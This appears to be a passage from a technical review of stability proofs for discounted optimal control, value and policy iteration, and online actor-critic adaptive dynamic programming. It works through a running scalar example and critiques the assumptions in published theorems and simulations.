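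De Brusse and colleagues also give an exact condition. The policy u = Kx stabilises the system if and only if there is a symmetric matrix X for which γP + X is positive definite and

KᵀRK + Q + (γ − 1)P + X − (A + BK)ᵀX(A + BK)

is positive definite too. The function γV + xᵀXx is then a Lyapunov function. To see that a suitable X always exists when the system is stable, take any quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀSx for it and set X = S − γP.

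In earlier work the term added to V was never negative. Here xᵀXx may be positive at some states and negative at others. De Brusse and colleagues call this freedom key to making the condition exact, but a positive definite X would also work, because any positive multiple of S is also a Lyapunov function and a large enough multiple makes X positive definite. An X of mixed sign allows a smaller correction to V. The condition is exact because X can be fitted to the system A + BK, whereas the detectability function W of the earlier proofs has to satisfy its inequality for every possible action. Checking the condition requires knowing A + BK, which is already enough to compute the eigenvalues, so the condition is more useful as a template for correcting a learned V than as a test for a known linear system.

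### Keeping a small γ and a stable policy

Sometimes γ is given as part of the problem, as in economics, or has to stay small because data are limited. The optimal policy may then be unstable, so the goal is to find a good policy that is stable. De Brusse and colleagues modify policy iteration to find one. Their algorithm starts from a stabilising gain K. Each round, it computes the gain that ordinary policy iteration would switch to, but moves only a fraction α of the way there, with α small enough that the new gain still stabilises the system.

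A suitable α always exists because the eigenvalues change continuously with the gain. For any α between 0 and 1, the discounted cost also never rises.

In the running example with γ = 0.2, the starting policy u = −1.5x has a value of 3.421x². The improved policy is u = −0.8125x, which would make the state grow by 19% per step. Moving halfway from the starting policy to this one gives u = −1.156x, which multiplies the state by 0.844 per step and lowers the value to 2.725x². In the next round, α has to be below 0.35.

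The iteration moves toward u = −x, where stability is lost. The value under that policy is 2.5x², so every stabilising linear policy has a cost at least 12% higher than the unstable optimum of 2.236x². As the policy approaches the boundary, the cost keeps falling, but the state converges more slowly and a smaller modelling error can destabilise the system. A designer who wants a safety margin has to stop the iteration early or require a minimum rate of convergence.

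In their own two-variable example, requiring stability raises the cost much less. They also compute a stabilising gain directly, using convex optimisation to keep it close to the unstable optimal gain, and its cost is within 0.1% of the optimum for every γ. A second design, which instead minimises an upper bound on the cost, has a cost up to 30% above the optimum.

### Nonlinear systems

Postoyan and colleagues prove stability for general nonlinear systems when γ is close enough to 1. They assume cost-controllability, meaning that V is at most some function b of the distance from the target, with the same b for every γ. They also assume detectability, meaning that there is a function W, as in the undiscounted proof, that increases by at most r(x, u) − a(x) at each step, where a is positive away from the target and grows with distance. W can be zero if the stage cost itself grows with distance.

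Dividing this bound by γ and adding it to the equation for the change in V cancels the stage cost. The function V + W/γ then changes in one step by at most

[ (1 − γ)b(x) − a(x) ] / γ.

The function falls wherever a(x) exceeds (1 − γ)b(x). Between any two positive distances from the target, the ratio a/b stays above some positive number, so a γ close enough to 1 makes the function fall throughout that range. But the ratio may approach zero near the target or far from it, so the general result is semiglobal practical stability. This means that for any bounded set of starting states and any neighbourhood of the target, there is a threshold for γ above which every trajectory from that set ends up in the neighbourhood.

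Both qualifications describe real behaviour. For "practical", take x' = x + u with stage cost x² + |u|. Moving straight to zero gives a total cost of x² + |x|, so b(x) = x² + |x| works for every γ. The optimal policy moves the state only to a distance of (1 − γ)/(2γ) from zero and leaves it there, because moving it closer would add more control cost than it would save in state cost. This distance is 0.056 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99. The proof gives a decrease at distances above (1 − γ)/γ, which overestimates the size of the true neighbourhood by a factor of two.

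Changing the running example's stage cost to log(1 + x²) + u² illustrates what "semiglobal" means. With γ = 0.9, never acting from x = 10 has a discounted cost of about 171, because the logarithm grows slowly even though the state doubles at each step. Any policy that brings the state to zero has a discounted control cost of at least 289, so the optimal policy doesn't do so. With γ = 0.99, the cost of never acting rises to about 14,000. The inequality a > (1 − γ)b then holds out to a distance of about 10.9 from zero, and the state converges from x = 10.

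Global convergence to the target itself needs a stronger assumption, that a/b stays above some positive number L at every state. V + W/γ then falls everywhere for γ above 1 − L. In the quadratic running example, a = x² and b = 5x² give 0.8 again. Benahmed, Postoyan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs*, apply a bound of this form to a nonlinear system with three state variables and two inputs:

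x₁' = x₁ + u₁, x₂' = x₂ + u₂, x₃' = x₃ + x₁u₂ − x₂u₁.

The third variable responds only to products of states and inputs, which makes it hard to control directly. With stage cost x₁² + x₂² + 10|x₃| + u₁² + u₂², they show that V is at most 22/5 times the part of the stage cost that depends on the state. This gives L = 5/22, so the system converges exponentially for γ above 17/22, or about 0.773. Such thresholds can be far above the true one, as with the bound of 0.8 in the running example.

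Their analysis also covers other weights on future costs. If the weight at step k stays between two positive constants, no threshold is needed. Weights that grow over time (γ above 1) also cause no difficulty if V is finite, because (1 − γ)V is then negative and any nonnegative stage cost away from the target therefore satisfies the decrease inequality.

### Random disturbances

If random noise enters at every step, the state can't converge to a point, and the undiscounted cost is usually infinite. Discounting is then what makes V finite. Add noise with mean zero and variance s² to the running example, so that x' = 2x + u + noise. The optimal policy for each γ stays the same, and the value function becomes

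V(x) = px² + γps²/(1 − γ).

The second term is the cost of all future noise, and it goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. But the difference in value between two states stays finite, and the stability argument depends only on such differences.

The decrease inequality also holds with the expected value of V(x') in place of V(x'). V falls on average where the stage cost exceeds (1 − γ)V, which here equals (1 − γ)px² + γps². For γ near 1, this happens when |x| is greater than about 1.08s. When |x| is smaller, V rises on average because the next disturbance is likely to push the state away from zero.

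*Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* turns this into a theorem for nonlinear systems. The theorem establishes recurrence, which means that the state keeps returning to a set around the target but may leave it between visits. It assumes stochastic versions of cost-controllability and detectability. For any bounded set of starting states, small margin and failure probability, there are a time limit T and a threshold for γ. For every γ between that threshold and 1, the state enters the recurrent set, enlarged by the margin, within T steps, except with at most the chosen failure probability. In the running example with γ near 1, the theorem's set is |x| ≤ 2.06s. This is about twice as wide as the region where V rises on average, because the theorem is based on only the state's part of the stage cost.

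A second result is that the state stays within some larger bounded set for any chosen length of time, with any chosen probability below 1. Together the two results guarantee that the state keeps returning far into the future, but not forever. For a fixed γ there may be distant states from which the optimal policy never brings the system back, as in the logarithmic example, and unbounded noise can eventually push the state that far. The paper borrows the analogy of a robot walking on rough ground, which is certain to fall some day but keeps returning to particular postures until it does. A γ closer to 1 increases the expected time to failure.

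The theorem also holds for near-optimal policies, but with a larger recurrent set. If the costs, dynamics and value functions are also suitably continuous, recurrence still holds under small errors in the measured state, the applied action and the model, and the permitted size of these errors does not depend on γ. The linear-quadratic problem meets these continuity conditions.

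## How much approximation error can the proof absorb?

Even a designer who knows the dynamics rarely has the exact value function. Value iteration must stop after finitely many rounds, and a critic with adjustable weights only approximates the result of each round. Both errors add terms to the decrease condition, and the stability proof holds as long as the stage cost exceeds their sum.

### Stopping value iteration early

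Let Vₖ be the result of k rounds of undiscounted value iteration. The greedy policy for Vₖ picks the action that minimises r(x, u) + Vₖ(x'). The minimum is the next iterate, so Vₖ₊₁(x) = r(x, u) + Vₖ(x'), and rearranging gives

Vₖ(x') − Vₖ(x) = [ Vₖ₊₁(x) − Vₖ(x) ] − r(x, u).

For the exact value function, the bracketed term is zero and the drop equals the stage cost. An iterate Vₖ that has not converged still decreases wherever the next update is smaller than the stage cost. When the iteration starts from zero, each round adds the cost of one more step, so the updates are never negative and can only make the decrease smaller.

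In the running example, the first iterates and their greedy policies are as follows.

| k | Vₖ | Next update | Greedy policy | Next state | Stage cost | Change in Vₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x² | 0 | 2x | x² | 0 |
| 1 | x² | 2x² | −x | x | 2x² | 0 |
| 2 | 3x² | x² | −1.5x | 0.5x | 3.25x² | −2.25x² |
| 3 | 4x² | 0.2x² | −1.6x | 0.4x | 3.56x² | −3.36x² |

Distance from the true value function predicts stability poorly here. The iterate 3x² is 29% below the optimal 4.236x², but its greedy policy already stabilises the system.

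### A stopping rule with guarantees

The usual stopping rule ends the iteration once the update falls below a constant. In the running example, no constant works at every state, because an update of 0.2x² exceeds any constant far enough from the target. Close to the target, the rule can stop the iteration too early. If only the states between −0.1 and 0.1 matter, a tolerance of 0.02 stops it at the update from x² to 3x², even though the greedy policy for x² does not move the state.

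In *When to stop value iteration*, Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2020) let the tolerance c(x) depend on the state and derive what each choice guarantees. They use the optimal value function V*, not the iterate, as the Lyapunov function. Vₖ₊₁(x) is the lowest possible cost over k + 1 steps. The first k steps of a plan that achieves this cost at least Vₖ(x), so the last step costs at most the update, Vₖ₊₁(x) − Vₖ(x). If this update is small, the plan ends close to the target, and continuing optimally from there costs little.

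Suppose the stage cost is at least a·s(x) and V* is at most b·s(x), where s measures distance from the target (x² in the running example). After one step of the greedy policy,

V*(x') − V*(x) ≤ −a·s(x) + (b/a)·c(x).

If the tolerance is proportional, c(x) = ε·s(x), and ε < a²/b, then V* decreases at every state and the state converges exponentially. A small constant tolerance guarantees only semiglobal practical stability, as does a discount factor γ close to 1 for general nonlinear systems.

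In the running example, a is 1, and the policy u = −2x shows that b = 5 is large enough, so ε must be below 0.2. The update from 4x² to 4.2x² narrowly fails this test, and the next one, from 4.2x² to 4.231x², passes. The rule therefore stops two rounds later than the table shows is necessary.

The extra rounds buy a guarantee on cost. Granzotto and colleagues show that V* exceeds the last iterate by at most (b/a)·c(x), and that the policy's actual cost exceeds V* by at most

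b³ε / [ a(a² − bε) ] · s(x).

This bound goes to infinity as ε approaches the stability threshold. It can also be very loose. In the running example, it allows an excess of 4.5x², while the true excess is below 0.0001x².

The paper's test system is x₁' = x₁ + u, x₂' = x₂ + u³, with stage cost |x₁|³ + |x₂| + |u|³. Here b is 14, so ε must be below 1/14. With ε = 0.01, the rule stopped at iteration 6, whereas an earlier bound, fixed before the computation starts, required 71. From the state (10, −1000), the cost over 40 steps was 77,313 for the policy of iteration 0 and 19,931 for that of iteration 3. Later iterations changed it by only a few percent. The computations used a grid of 340² states and 909 possible actions. The theorem assumes exact iterates, so it does not cover errors from the grid.

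### Starting from a stabilising policy

The updates change sign if the iteration starts from the value function of a policy that already stabilises the system. Policy iteration is the classical case. Let V be the value function of a stabilising policy, and let the improved policy minimise r(x, u) + V(x') at every state. The old policy achieves exactly V(x) for this sum, so the improved one achieves at most V(x). Hence, under the improved policy,

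V(x') − V(x) ≤ −r(x, u).

The old value function is therefore also a Lyapunov function for the new policy. Summing the inequality along a trajectory shows that the new policy's total cost is finite and no greater than V, so the argument applies again in the next round. For linear systems with quadratic costs, David Kleinman proved in 1968 that every policy in the sequence stabilises the system and that the sequence converges to the optimum. His result was for continuous time, and Gary Hewer proved the discrete-time version in 1971.

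In the running example, the policy u = −1.1x barely stabilises the system, shrinking the state by only 10% per step, and its value function is 11.63x². One round of policy iteration gives u = −1.842x, with value 4.50x², and a second gives u = −1.637x, with value 4.238x².

Bertsekas removes the need for a stabilising initial policy by allowing infinite values. Under u = −x, the value is infinite everywhere except at zero. The only action that makes r(x, u) + V(x') finite is u = −2x, which reaches the target in one step, so the next policy has value 5x². In systems that need several steps to reach the target, states one step away get a finite value first, then states two steps away, and so on. He proves convergence to the optimal cost whenever policies that reach the target in finitely many steps can come arbitrarily close to that cost. But a critic with finite weights can't represent an infinite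 value, so approximate versions still need a stabilising policy to start from.

*Stabilizing Value Iteration with and without Approximation Errors* (Heydari, 2014) proves that value iteration also keeps every policy stabilising if it starts this way. The first round cannot raise the value, for the same reason as in policy iteration, and by induction neither can any later round. The bracket in the early-stopping identity is therefore never positive, so each Vₖ falls by at least the stage cost under its greedy policy. Starting from 11.63x², successive rounds give 4.68x², 4.30x² and 4.245x². Policy iteration gets closer to the optimal value per round, but each round requires computing an infinite sum of costs, while a round of value iteration requires only a single substitution.

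A controller may also switch to each new policy as it becomes available. Stability under each policy separately does not guarantee stability under switching, because each policy has its own Lyapunov function and a switch could raise the value. Here Vₖ₊₁ is never above Vₖ, so switching never raises the value. Heydari shows that the total cost along the trajectory is at most V₀ at the starting state, so the state converges, provided it stays in the region that the iteration covers.

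### Errors in the critic

Now let V̂ be an approximate critic and let the controller use its greedy policy. Write the Bellman residual with its sign, e(x) = V̂(x) − [r(x, u) + V̂(x')]. Then

V̂(x') − V̂(x) = −r(x, u) − e(x).

Early stopping is the special case in which the residual e is minus the next update. If the residual is at most ε in absolute value, V̂ falls wherever the stage cost exceeds ε. Elsewhere it may rise, but by no more than ε per step. If the stage cost is small only near the target and V̂ has bounded level sets, the state ends up in a neighbourhood of the target that shrinks with ε. This property is called practical stability.

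Suppose that training on the states between −1 and 1 produces the critic 4.236x² + 0.1x, which is correct except for the linear term. The greedy policy then gives x' = 0.382x − 0.0095, so the state settles at about −0.015. The residual reaches 0.062 at the edge of the training region. Using 0.062 as ε, the bound guarantees a decrease only at distances above about 0.14 from the origin, nine times the distance at which the state settles.

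An error in the quadratic term does less harm. The critic 4x² has a residual of −0.2x², which is smaller in magnitude than the stage cost of 3.56x² at every state except zero, so the state converges to the target itself. Exact convergence therefore depends on how the residual compares with the stage cost near the target, where both are small.

Heydari (2014), in *Theoretical and Numerical Analysis of Approximate Dynamic Programming with Approximation Errors*, assumes that the error function approximation adds in each iteration is at most c·q(x), where q(x) is the stage cost when the action is zero and c is a constant below 1. If q is quadratic, a critic made of quadratic and higher-order terms can meet this condition, but a critic with constant or linear terms meets it only if the weights on those terms are exactly right.

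The proportional bound also keeps errors from accumulating over the rounds. A constant error of 0.01 per round would raise the critic without limit, or by a total of up to 0.01/(1 − γ) with a discount factor γ. An error between −c·q(x) and c·q(x) has the same effect as changing the stage cost by that amount, so the approximate critic always lies between the exact iterates for two altered problems, one with c·q(x) added to the stage cost and one with it subtracted. In the running example with c = 0.15, these iterates approach 4.41x² and 4.06x², each about 4% from the true value function.

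### One budget for three errors

A trained actor adds a third error, since it only approximates the greedy policy. Let δ(x) be the size of the update at which training stops, and μ(x) the actor's error in the action. Let L bound how fast the stage cost and the critic's value at the next state, taken together, can change with the action. By Heydari's theorem, V̂ falls at every state except the target if

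c·q(x) + δ(x) + L·|μ(x)| < q(x).

The proof holds as long as the combined error from the critic, early stopping and the actor stays below the state's part of the stage cost. The designer can estimate every term after training. If the errors from the critic and early stopping already reach that limit, a better actor won't help, and the critic needs more features or neurons.

The inequality holds only on the region where the critic was accurate, usually the region that supplied the training data. If a trajectory leaves this region, the guarantee no longer applies. Trajectories that start inside the largest level set of V̂ that fits within the region can't leave that set, so it serves as the estimated region of attraction.

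Heydari applies this to a spacecraft that has to move to a given circular orbit, with four state variables and two thrust components. He trained the first critic, which used quadratic and cubic terms, on 500 random states with every component between −0.3 and 0.3, then measured the errors on a grid of 20,000 states. The value of c was 0.15, and the actor's error stayed below 22% of what the budget allowed. From one test state, the controller's cost was 4.1168, compared with an optimum of 4.1161.

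Yet the guarantee did not cover that test state, where V̂ was 4.10, because the largest level set inside the training region was V̂ ≤ 1.05. Widening the training region to ±0.5 made the same critic less accurate, raising c to about 0.7. The actor's error then exceeded its allowance by 20%, and the stability guarantee no longer held anywhere. Adding fourth- and fifth-order terms to the critic and using a richer actor reduced c to 0.26 and expanded the guaranteed level set to V̂ ≤ 4.16, just enough to include the test state.

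All three controllers performed about equally well from that state in simulation, so the conditions are conservative. But the check is too lenient in another respect, because it tests only grid points and proves nothing about the states between them. With 20,000 states in four dimensions, the grid has only about 12 values per component.

### Errors in every round

The budget applies to a finished critic because it uses the size of the last update. *Stability Analysis of Optimal Adaptive Control using Value Iteration with Approximation Errors* (Heydari, 2017) gives a bound that covers every round in advance, again starting from a stabilising policy. With approximation errors, a round can raise the critic slightly instead of lowering it. The rise is at most 2c times a sum of state costs along a trajectory, and the value function of the initial policy bounds that sum.

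Suppose the initial policy's value is at most g·q(x). His conditions are then:

- 4gc < (1 − c)² for a controller that keeps any one of the resulting policies;
- 8gc < (1 − c)² for a controller that moves from each policy to the next, after any number of steps.

The second condition is stricter because the critic can now also rise at a switch. In the running example, starting from u = −1.5x gives g = 4.33, so the proof allows an error of up to 5.2% of x² per round for a fixed policy and 2.7% for a changing one. Starting from the slower policy u = −1.1x reduces these limits to 2.1% and 1.1%.

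For the changing policy, the estimated region of attraction must also allow for the errors. If the level set V* ≤ ρ fits inside the training region, every trajectory that starts where the initial critic is at most (1 − c)ρ stays inside and converges. V* is unknown but never below q, so it is enough to choose ρ small enough that the set q ≤ ρ fits.

Heydari tested the fixed-policy condition on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables. A polynomial critic trained on 200 random states had c = 0.0021 on a separate grid of 1,681 states. With g = 24.13 the limit was 0.010, so the critic passed easily. It also met the limit for a changing policy, which was about 0.005 using the same numbers.

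These theorems allow the policy to change while the system runs, but they assume each critic's error is already within the bound, which is harder to ensure when the critic learns from the system's own data. They also assume the model predicts x' correctly, so modelling error would need its own term in the error budget.

### Suboptimal policies and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning often produces a policy without an accurate value function. The policy still has an exact value function, and a stability proof can use it even if no one has computed it. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far from optimal a policy can be before this proof fails.

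Suppose the optimal value is at most C·q(x) and the policy's value exceeds the optimum by at most δ·q(x). The stage cost is at least q(x), so the decrease inequality for discounted costs, r > (1 − γ)V, holds at every state except the target if

C + δ < 1/(1 − γ).

For the running example, this leaves the following room.

| γ | Optimal value | Value must stay below | Permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
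| 0.75 | 4x² | 4x² | none |
| 0.8 | 4.06x² | 5x² | 0.94x² |
| 0.9 | 4.16x² | 10x² | 5.84x² |
| 0.99 | 4.23x² | 100x² | 95.8x² |

At γ = 0.9, the slow policy u = −1.1x has a discounted cost of 8.2x² and passes the test. The policy u = −1.05x also stabilises the system, but it has a discounted cost of 11.2x² and fails the test.

A larger γ thus tolerates much worse policies, but Westenbroek and colleagues point out that learning also needs more data as γ increases, so with limited data the gap may grow. The condition must hold at every state, including states close to the target, where q(x) is tiny. Training normally minimises the average cost over a distribution of starting states, and this average can be low even when the relative gap is large at some of those states.

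Their remedy is to change the cost so that a small γ is enough. They choose a candidate control Lyapunov function W and add W(x') − W(x) to every stage cost, which rewards actions that lower W. If Ṽ is the value function for the new cost, the function W + γṼ changes in one step by

−r(x, u) + (1 − γ)Ṽ(x).

This has the same form as before, except that Ṽ can be much smaller than the original value function and can even be negative. Without discounting, the added terms cancel along a trajectory that converges to the target, leaving only −W at the starting state, so the optimal policy stays the same. With a small γ, the optimal policy can change a lot. In the running example at γ = 0.2, the state diverges under the original optimal policy, but adding W = x² gives an optimal policy that shrinks the state by 19% per step. With W = 5x², which is the value function of u = −2x, Ṽ is negative and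 W + γṼ falls by more than the stage cost.

W can come from a rough model. For a four-legged robot, Westenbroek and colleagues derived it from a simplified linear model and learned a precise tracking controller from five minutes of real data. For a cart-pole, a cart that has to swing up and balance a pole, they used a value function learned in simulation, and the controller succeeded after one 10-second trajectory on the real machine. These trials are good evidence that a value function from an imperfect model can guide learning on hardware, but they don't prove that the learned controllers are stable. A proof would require a bound on the optimality gap at every state.

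## Can stability be proved while the critic is still learning?

The error budgets so far apply to a critic that has finished training. An online ADP controller runs the system while its critic and actor are still learning, so the state and both sets of weights change together and affect one another. Errors in the critic cause errors in the actor's updates, and a poor actor can drive the state out of the region where the critic's features are accurate.

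Adaptive control is the study of controllers that adjust their own parameters in operation. Its standard method for such loops is to treat the parameter errors as extra state variables and look for one Lyapunov function that covers both them and the state. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis and Frank Lewis applied this method to actor-critic learning in 2010. Vamvoudakis (2011), in *Online Learning Algorithms for Differential Dynamic Games and Optimal Control*, restates the algorithm and gives the full proof for continuous-time systems dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u with known f and g and stage cost Q(x) + uᵀRu.

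### How the critic learns

The critic is a weighted sum of features, V̂(x) = Wᵀφ(x). Let σ = ∇φ(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) be the rate at which the features change along the trajectory, so that Wᵀσ is the rate of change of V̂. The Hamiltonian error, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman residual, is

e = Wᵀσ + Q(x) + uᵀRu.

It is zero when V̂ falls exactly as fast as cost accumulates. The critic follows normalised gradient descent on e²/2:

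dW/dt = −α σe / (1 + σᵀσ)²,

where α is the learning rate. The denominator stops a large state from causing an arbitrarily large update.

Take the continuous-time running example, dx/dt = 2x + u with cost x² + u². Let the critic be V̂ = wx² and the policy u = −vx. Then σ = −2(v − 2)x², and

e = x²[1 + v² − 2w(v − 2)].

For v = 3, the error is zero at w = 5, the exact value of the policy u = −3x. The critic therefore learns the value of the current policy and approaches the optimal 4.236 only as the actor improves.

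### Why the data must keep varying

Under a stabilising policy, this critic soon runs out of data and stops learning, because σ goes to zero as x does. Starting from x = 1 under u = −3x with α = 1, the critic removes only 18% of its initial weight error, however long the system runs. Starting farther from zero hardly helps, because the normalisation limits the total correction to 22%.

Persistence of excitation rules this out. With σ̄ = σ/(1 + σᵀσ), it requires a window length T and a positive number κ such that, at every time t,

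∫ σ̄σ̄ᵀ dτ ≥ κI, integrated from t to t + T.

Every window must therefore contain data that are informative about every combination of the weights. If it does, and the policy is fixed, the weight error shrinks exponentially to a residual size. Vamvoudakis's bound on this residual is proportional to the approximation error of the features and inversely proportional to κ, so weakly informative data give a loose guarantee.

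With a single weight, the condition holds only if the state never settles at the target, but the controller is meant to make it settle there. The usual compromise is to add probing noise to the action and switch it off once the weights stop changing. Vamvoudakis and colleagues point out that no one can check the condition during learning for a general nonlinear system, because it depends on all future data.

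### One function for the state and the weights

The actor has the form of the greedy policy but its own weights, u = −½R⁻¹gᵀ∇φᵀWₐ. Let W* be the ideal weights, those with which the features best approximate the optimal value function V*. The composite Lyapunov function is

L = V*(x) + ‖W* − W‖²/(2α) + ‖W* − Wₐ‖²/(2β),

where β is the actor's learning rate. No one can evaluate L, because V* and W* are unknown. The proof needs only the sign of its derivative.

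The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives the derivative of the first term. If u* is the optimal action and u the action actually applied,

dV*/dt = −Q(x) − u*ᵀRu* + 2u*ᵀR(u* − u).

The first two terms are the usual decrease by the stage cost. The last term comes from the actor's imperfection and can have either sign. In the running example, the right-hand side is −18.94x² + 8.47(4.236 − v)x², which is negative exactly when v > 2, the condition for the current policy to be stabilising.

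The critic's rule contributes −(σ̄ᵀ(W* − W))² and several products of critic and actor errors. Ordinary gradient descent for the actor would leave some of these products uncontrolled, so Vamvoudakis designs the actor's rule backwards from the proof:

dWₐ/dt = −β[ F₂Wₐ − F₁σ̄ᵀW − ¼D(x)Wₐ(mᵀW) ],

with D = ∇φ g R⁻¹gᵀ∇φᵀ and m = σ/(1 + σᵀσ)². The last term cancels a product of unknown sign in dL/dt. The first contributes a negative square of the actor's error, which can outweigh the remaining products if the designer chooses the gains F₁ and F₂ well.

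Let z collect the state, the excited part of the critic's error, σ̄ᵀ(W* − W), and the actor's error. The sum of all terms then has the form

dL/dt ≤ −μ‖z‖² + d‖z‖ + c,

with positive constants μ, d and c. The quadratic term wins when z is large, so L falls whenever

‖z‖ > d/(2μ) + √(d²/(4μ²) + c/μ).

L may increase close to the target and the ideal weights, so the proof gives only ultimate boundedness, meaning that the state and weights eventually enter a region around these values and stay there. With persistence of excitation, the bound covers the whole critic error, W* − W, rather than only σ̄ᵀ(W* − W).

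Better features would not shrink this region to a point, because the constant d contains F₂W*, which comes from the actor's rule and remains when the approximation error is zero. Dierks (2010) uses a different tuning rule and also proves ultimate boundedness in general, but obtains asymptotic convergence to the optimal control when there is no approximation error.

### Constants that nobody has in advance

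The gains F₁ and F₂ have to make a certain matrix positive definite, but that matrix contains W*, the weights that the critic has yet to learn. An upper bound on W* would be enough, but the designer has to assume one. The same applies to the approximation error and its gradient, the number of features above which the theorem holds, and κ.

These constants also determine whether the theorem guarantees anything. The proof bounds the features and their gradients by constants, which for polynomial features is possible only on a bounded region. In the running example on |x| ≤ r, D is at most 4r², so c is at least ¼ · 4.236² · 4r² = 17.9r². Since μ is at most 1, L is guaranteed to fall only outside a radius of at least 4.2r. For every r, that is well beyond the region where the bounds hold, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this system.

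The actor's rule as printed does fail here, so the problem is not just a loose estimate. If v > 2, w > 0 and there is no probing noise, σ is negative and all three terms of the rule decrease v. At v = 2, σ is zero and only the term −βF₂v remains, so v falls below 2 and can never return. From then on the state grows. With β = F₂ = 1, an actor that starts at the optimum, v = 4.236, loses stability within 0.75 time units.

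Vamvoudakis's simulations went better. The first used a linear model of an F-16 aircraft with three state variables and six critic weights. After 800 seconds with probing noise, every weight was within 1.5% of the solution of the Riccati equation. The model is stable without any control, so this run tests learning more than stabilisation. The second simulation used a nonlinear system with two state variables, whose target state is unstable without control. After 80 seconds, each critic weight was within 0.002 of its value in the optimal value function, ½x₁² + x₂².

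In both runs the actor's weights ended up equal to the critic's. Once the state is near zero, the printed rule only makes the actor's weights decay towards zero, so it would not keep them equal to the critic's. The simulations probably used a rule that pulls the actor's weights towards the critic's, as later designs do explicitly.

### Bounded weights without a bounded state

Leaving V* out of the composite function makes the proof easier, but its conclusion then doesn't cover the state. *Complete Stability Analysis of a Heuristic Approximate Dynamic Programming Control Design* (Sokolov, Kozma and colleagues, 2013) studies a discrete-time method whose critic takes both the state and the action as inputs. The actor can therefore improve by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action, without a model of the system. Both networks have a hidden layer, and gradient descent adjusts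 all their weights, whereas an earlier analysis covered only the output layers.

Their Lyapunov function is a sum of four squared weight errors, one for each layer of each network. It decreases outside a bounded region if the two learning rates are small enough. Unlike the earlier analysis, the theorem does not restrict the discount factor. This is consistent with the earlier examples in which a small γ destabilises the system, because the theorem is about the weights, and a critic can settle on the correct value of a policy that lets the state diverge.

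The proof also assumes that the state is bounded. The size of the final region depends on an upper bound for the state, and the permitted learning rates shrink as the largest state encountered grows. Setting these rates in advance therefore requires knowing that the system stays bounded, which is what a stability proof should establish.

Experiments by Sokolov and colleagues show that training the hidden layers helps in practice. On a cart-pole with an initial pole angle of 2 degrees, the fully trained controller settled after about 3,000 steps, while a controller with only its output layers trained let the cart drift off its track after about 6,000. But they froze the weights before these tests, so the results don't show that the system is stable during learning. Each training run consisted of 100 trials, and a trial could end with the pole falling over.

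### Learning the dynamics at the same time

Vamvoudakis's critic needs f and g to compute σ. *A novel actor–critic–identifier architecture for approximate optimal control of uncertain nonlinear systems* (Bhasin, Kamalapurkar and colleagues, 2013) adds a third network, the identifier, which learns the dynamics while the other two learn the value and the policy. The critic then computes its error with the identifier's estimate of dx/dt. *Approximate N-Player Nonzero-Sum Game Solution for an Uncertain Continuous Nonlinear System* (Johnson, Kamalapurkar and colleagues, 2015) extends the design to several controllers with different costs, each with its own actor and critic. Errors in g are harder to handle because g also appears in the formula for the action. *Adaptive Actor-Critic Based Optimal Regulation for Drift-Free Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Dani and Bhasin, 2024) treats this case for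 systems with f = 0, such as wheeled robots.

In *Lyapunov-based adaptive deep system identification for approximate dynamic programming*, Makumi, Patil and Dixon (2025) use a deep network as the identifier and update all its layers continuously. Earlier deep identifiers adjusted only the output layer in real time and retrained the inner layers on batches of data. Their method assumes that g is known and f is unknown.

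Sensors measure the state but not its derivative, so the identifier can't compare its prediction with dx/dt directly. Instead, an observer tracks the measured state and estimates the current value of f from its tracking error. A least-squares update then adjusts the network's weights using the difference between this estimate and the network's output.

The observer alone could compute σ at the current state. The network also estimates f at states the system is not visiting, so the critic can evaluate its Hamiltonian error there too. Makumi and colleagues call this Bellman error extrapolation. In the running example, if the critic with α = 1 also evaluates its error continuously at x = 1, then for v = 3, σ there stays at −2. The weight error decays at least as fast as e^(−0.16t), even after the real state has reached zero. Without extrapolation, the error would stall at 82% of its initial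 size.

Extrapolation replaces the excitation condition on the critic with a condition on points that the designer chooses. But the identifier now needs exciting data, because errors in f at the chosen points cause errors in the critic. The proof that the identifier's weights converge to a neighbourhood of their ideal values assumes that the network's gradients are persistently exciting. If they are not, a small decay term in the update still keeps the errors bounded, but they may be too large for extrapolation to be useful.

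For the rest of the loop, the composite function L again consists of V* and the squared errors of the critic and actor. The result is again ultimate boundedness, and it holds only if the initial state and the initial weight errors are together small enough. They share one limit because both contribute to L. Suppose that the features in the running example are accurate for |x| ≤ 1 and that both learning rates are 1. The largest usable level set is then L ≤ 4.236. If the actor and critic weights each start with an error of 2, the weight terms contribute 4 to L, so the initial state must satisfy |x| ≤ 0.236. Higher learning rates reduce the weights' contribution to L but enlarge some of the error terms that must be dominated in the proof.

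The actor's rule in this design pulls Wₐ towards the critic's weights, with a gain of 15 in the simulation, and towards zero, with a gain of only 0.1. This avoids the failure described above but adds a condition on the gains to keep the actor from following a wrong critic too closely. A number measuring how well the extrapolation points determine the critic's weights must exceed three times the ratio of the actor's gain to the critic's. In the simulation these gains are 15 and 0.1, so the number must exceed 450. The normalisation in the critic's rule, with the published initial values, limits it to about 0.17.

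The simulated controller therefore does not meet the conditions of the theorem. It still worked. On the same nonlinear system that Vamvoudakis used, the state converged in about 3 seconds, compared with 7 for an identifier that retrained its inner layers once. The error in the learned dynamics was about half as large, 2.407 against 4.800. The results are good evidence for continuous training of all layers, but the stability of that particular run rests on the simulation alone. (The published comparison with the optimal value function is also unreliable, because ½x₁² + x₂² is optimal for a different cost from the one in the simulation.)

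### Stored data in place of constant excitation

Vamvoudakis and colleagues relax persistence of excitation by reusing past data instead of extrapolating. Their critic stores some past states and actions and keeps reducing the Hamiltonian error at these as well as at the current state. Once the stored vectors σ span the space of weights, the critic needs no new excitation. The designer can check this condition on data already collected, whereas persistence of excitation also depends on future data.

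In a test on a Van der Pol oscillator with a limited input, the critic's weights converged in about 5 seconds when the method used stored data and added probing noise only for the first second. Without stored data, the weights took about 20 seconds to converge under strong probing noise, and weaker noise left them at wrong values.

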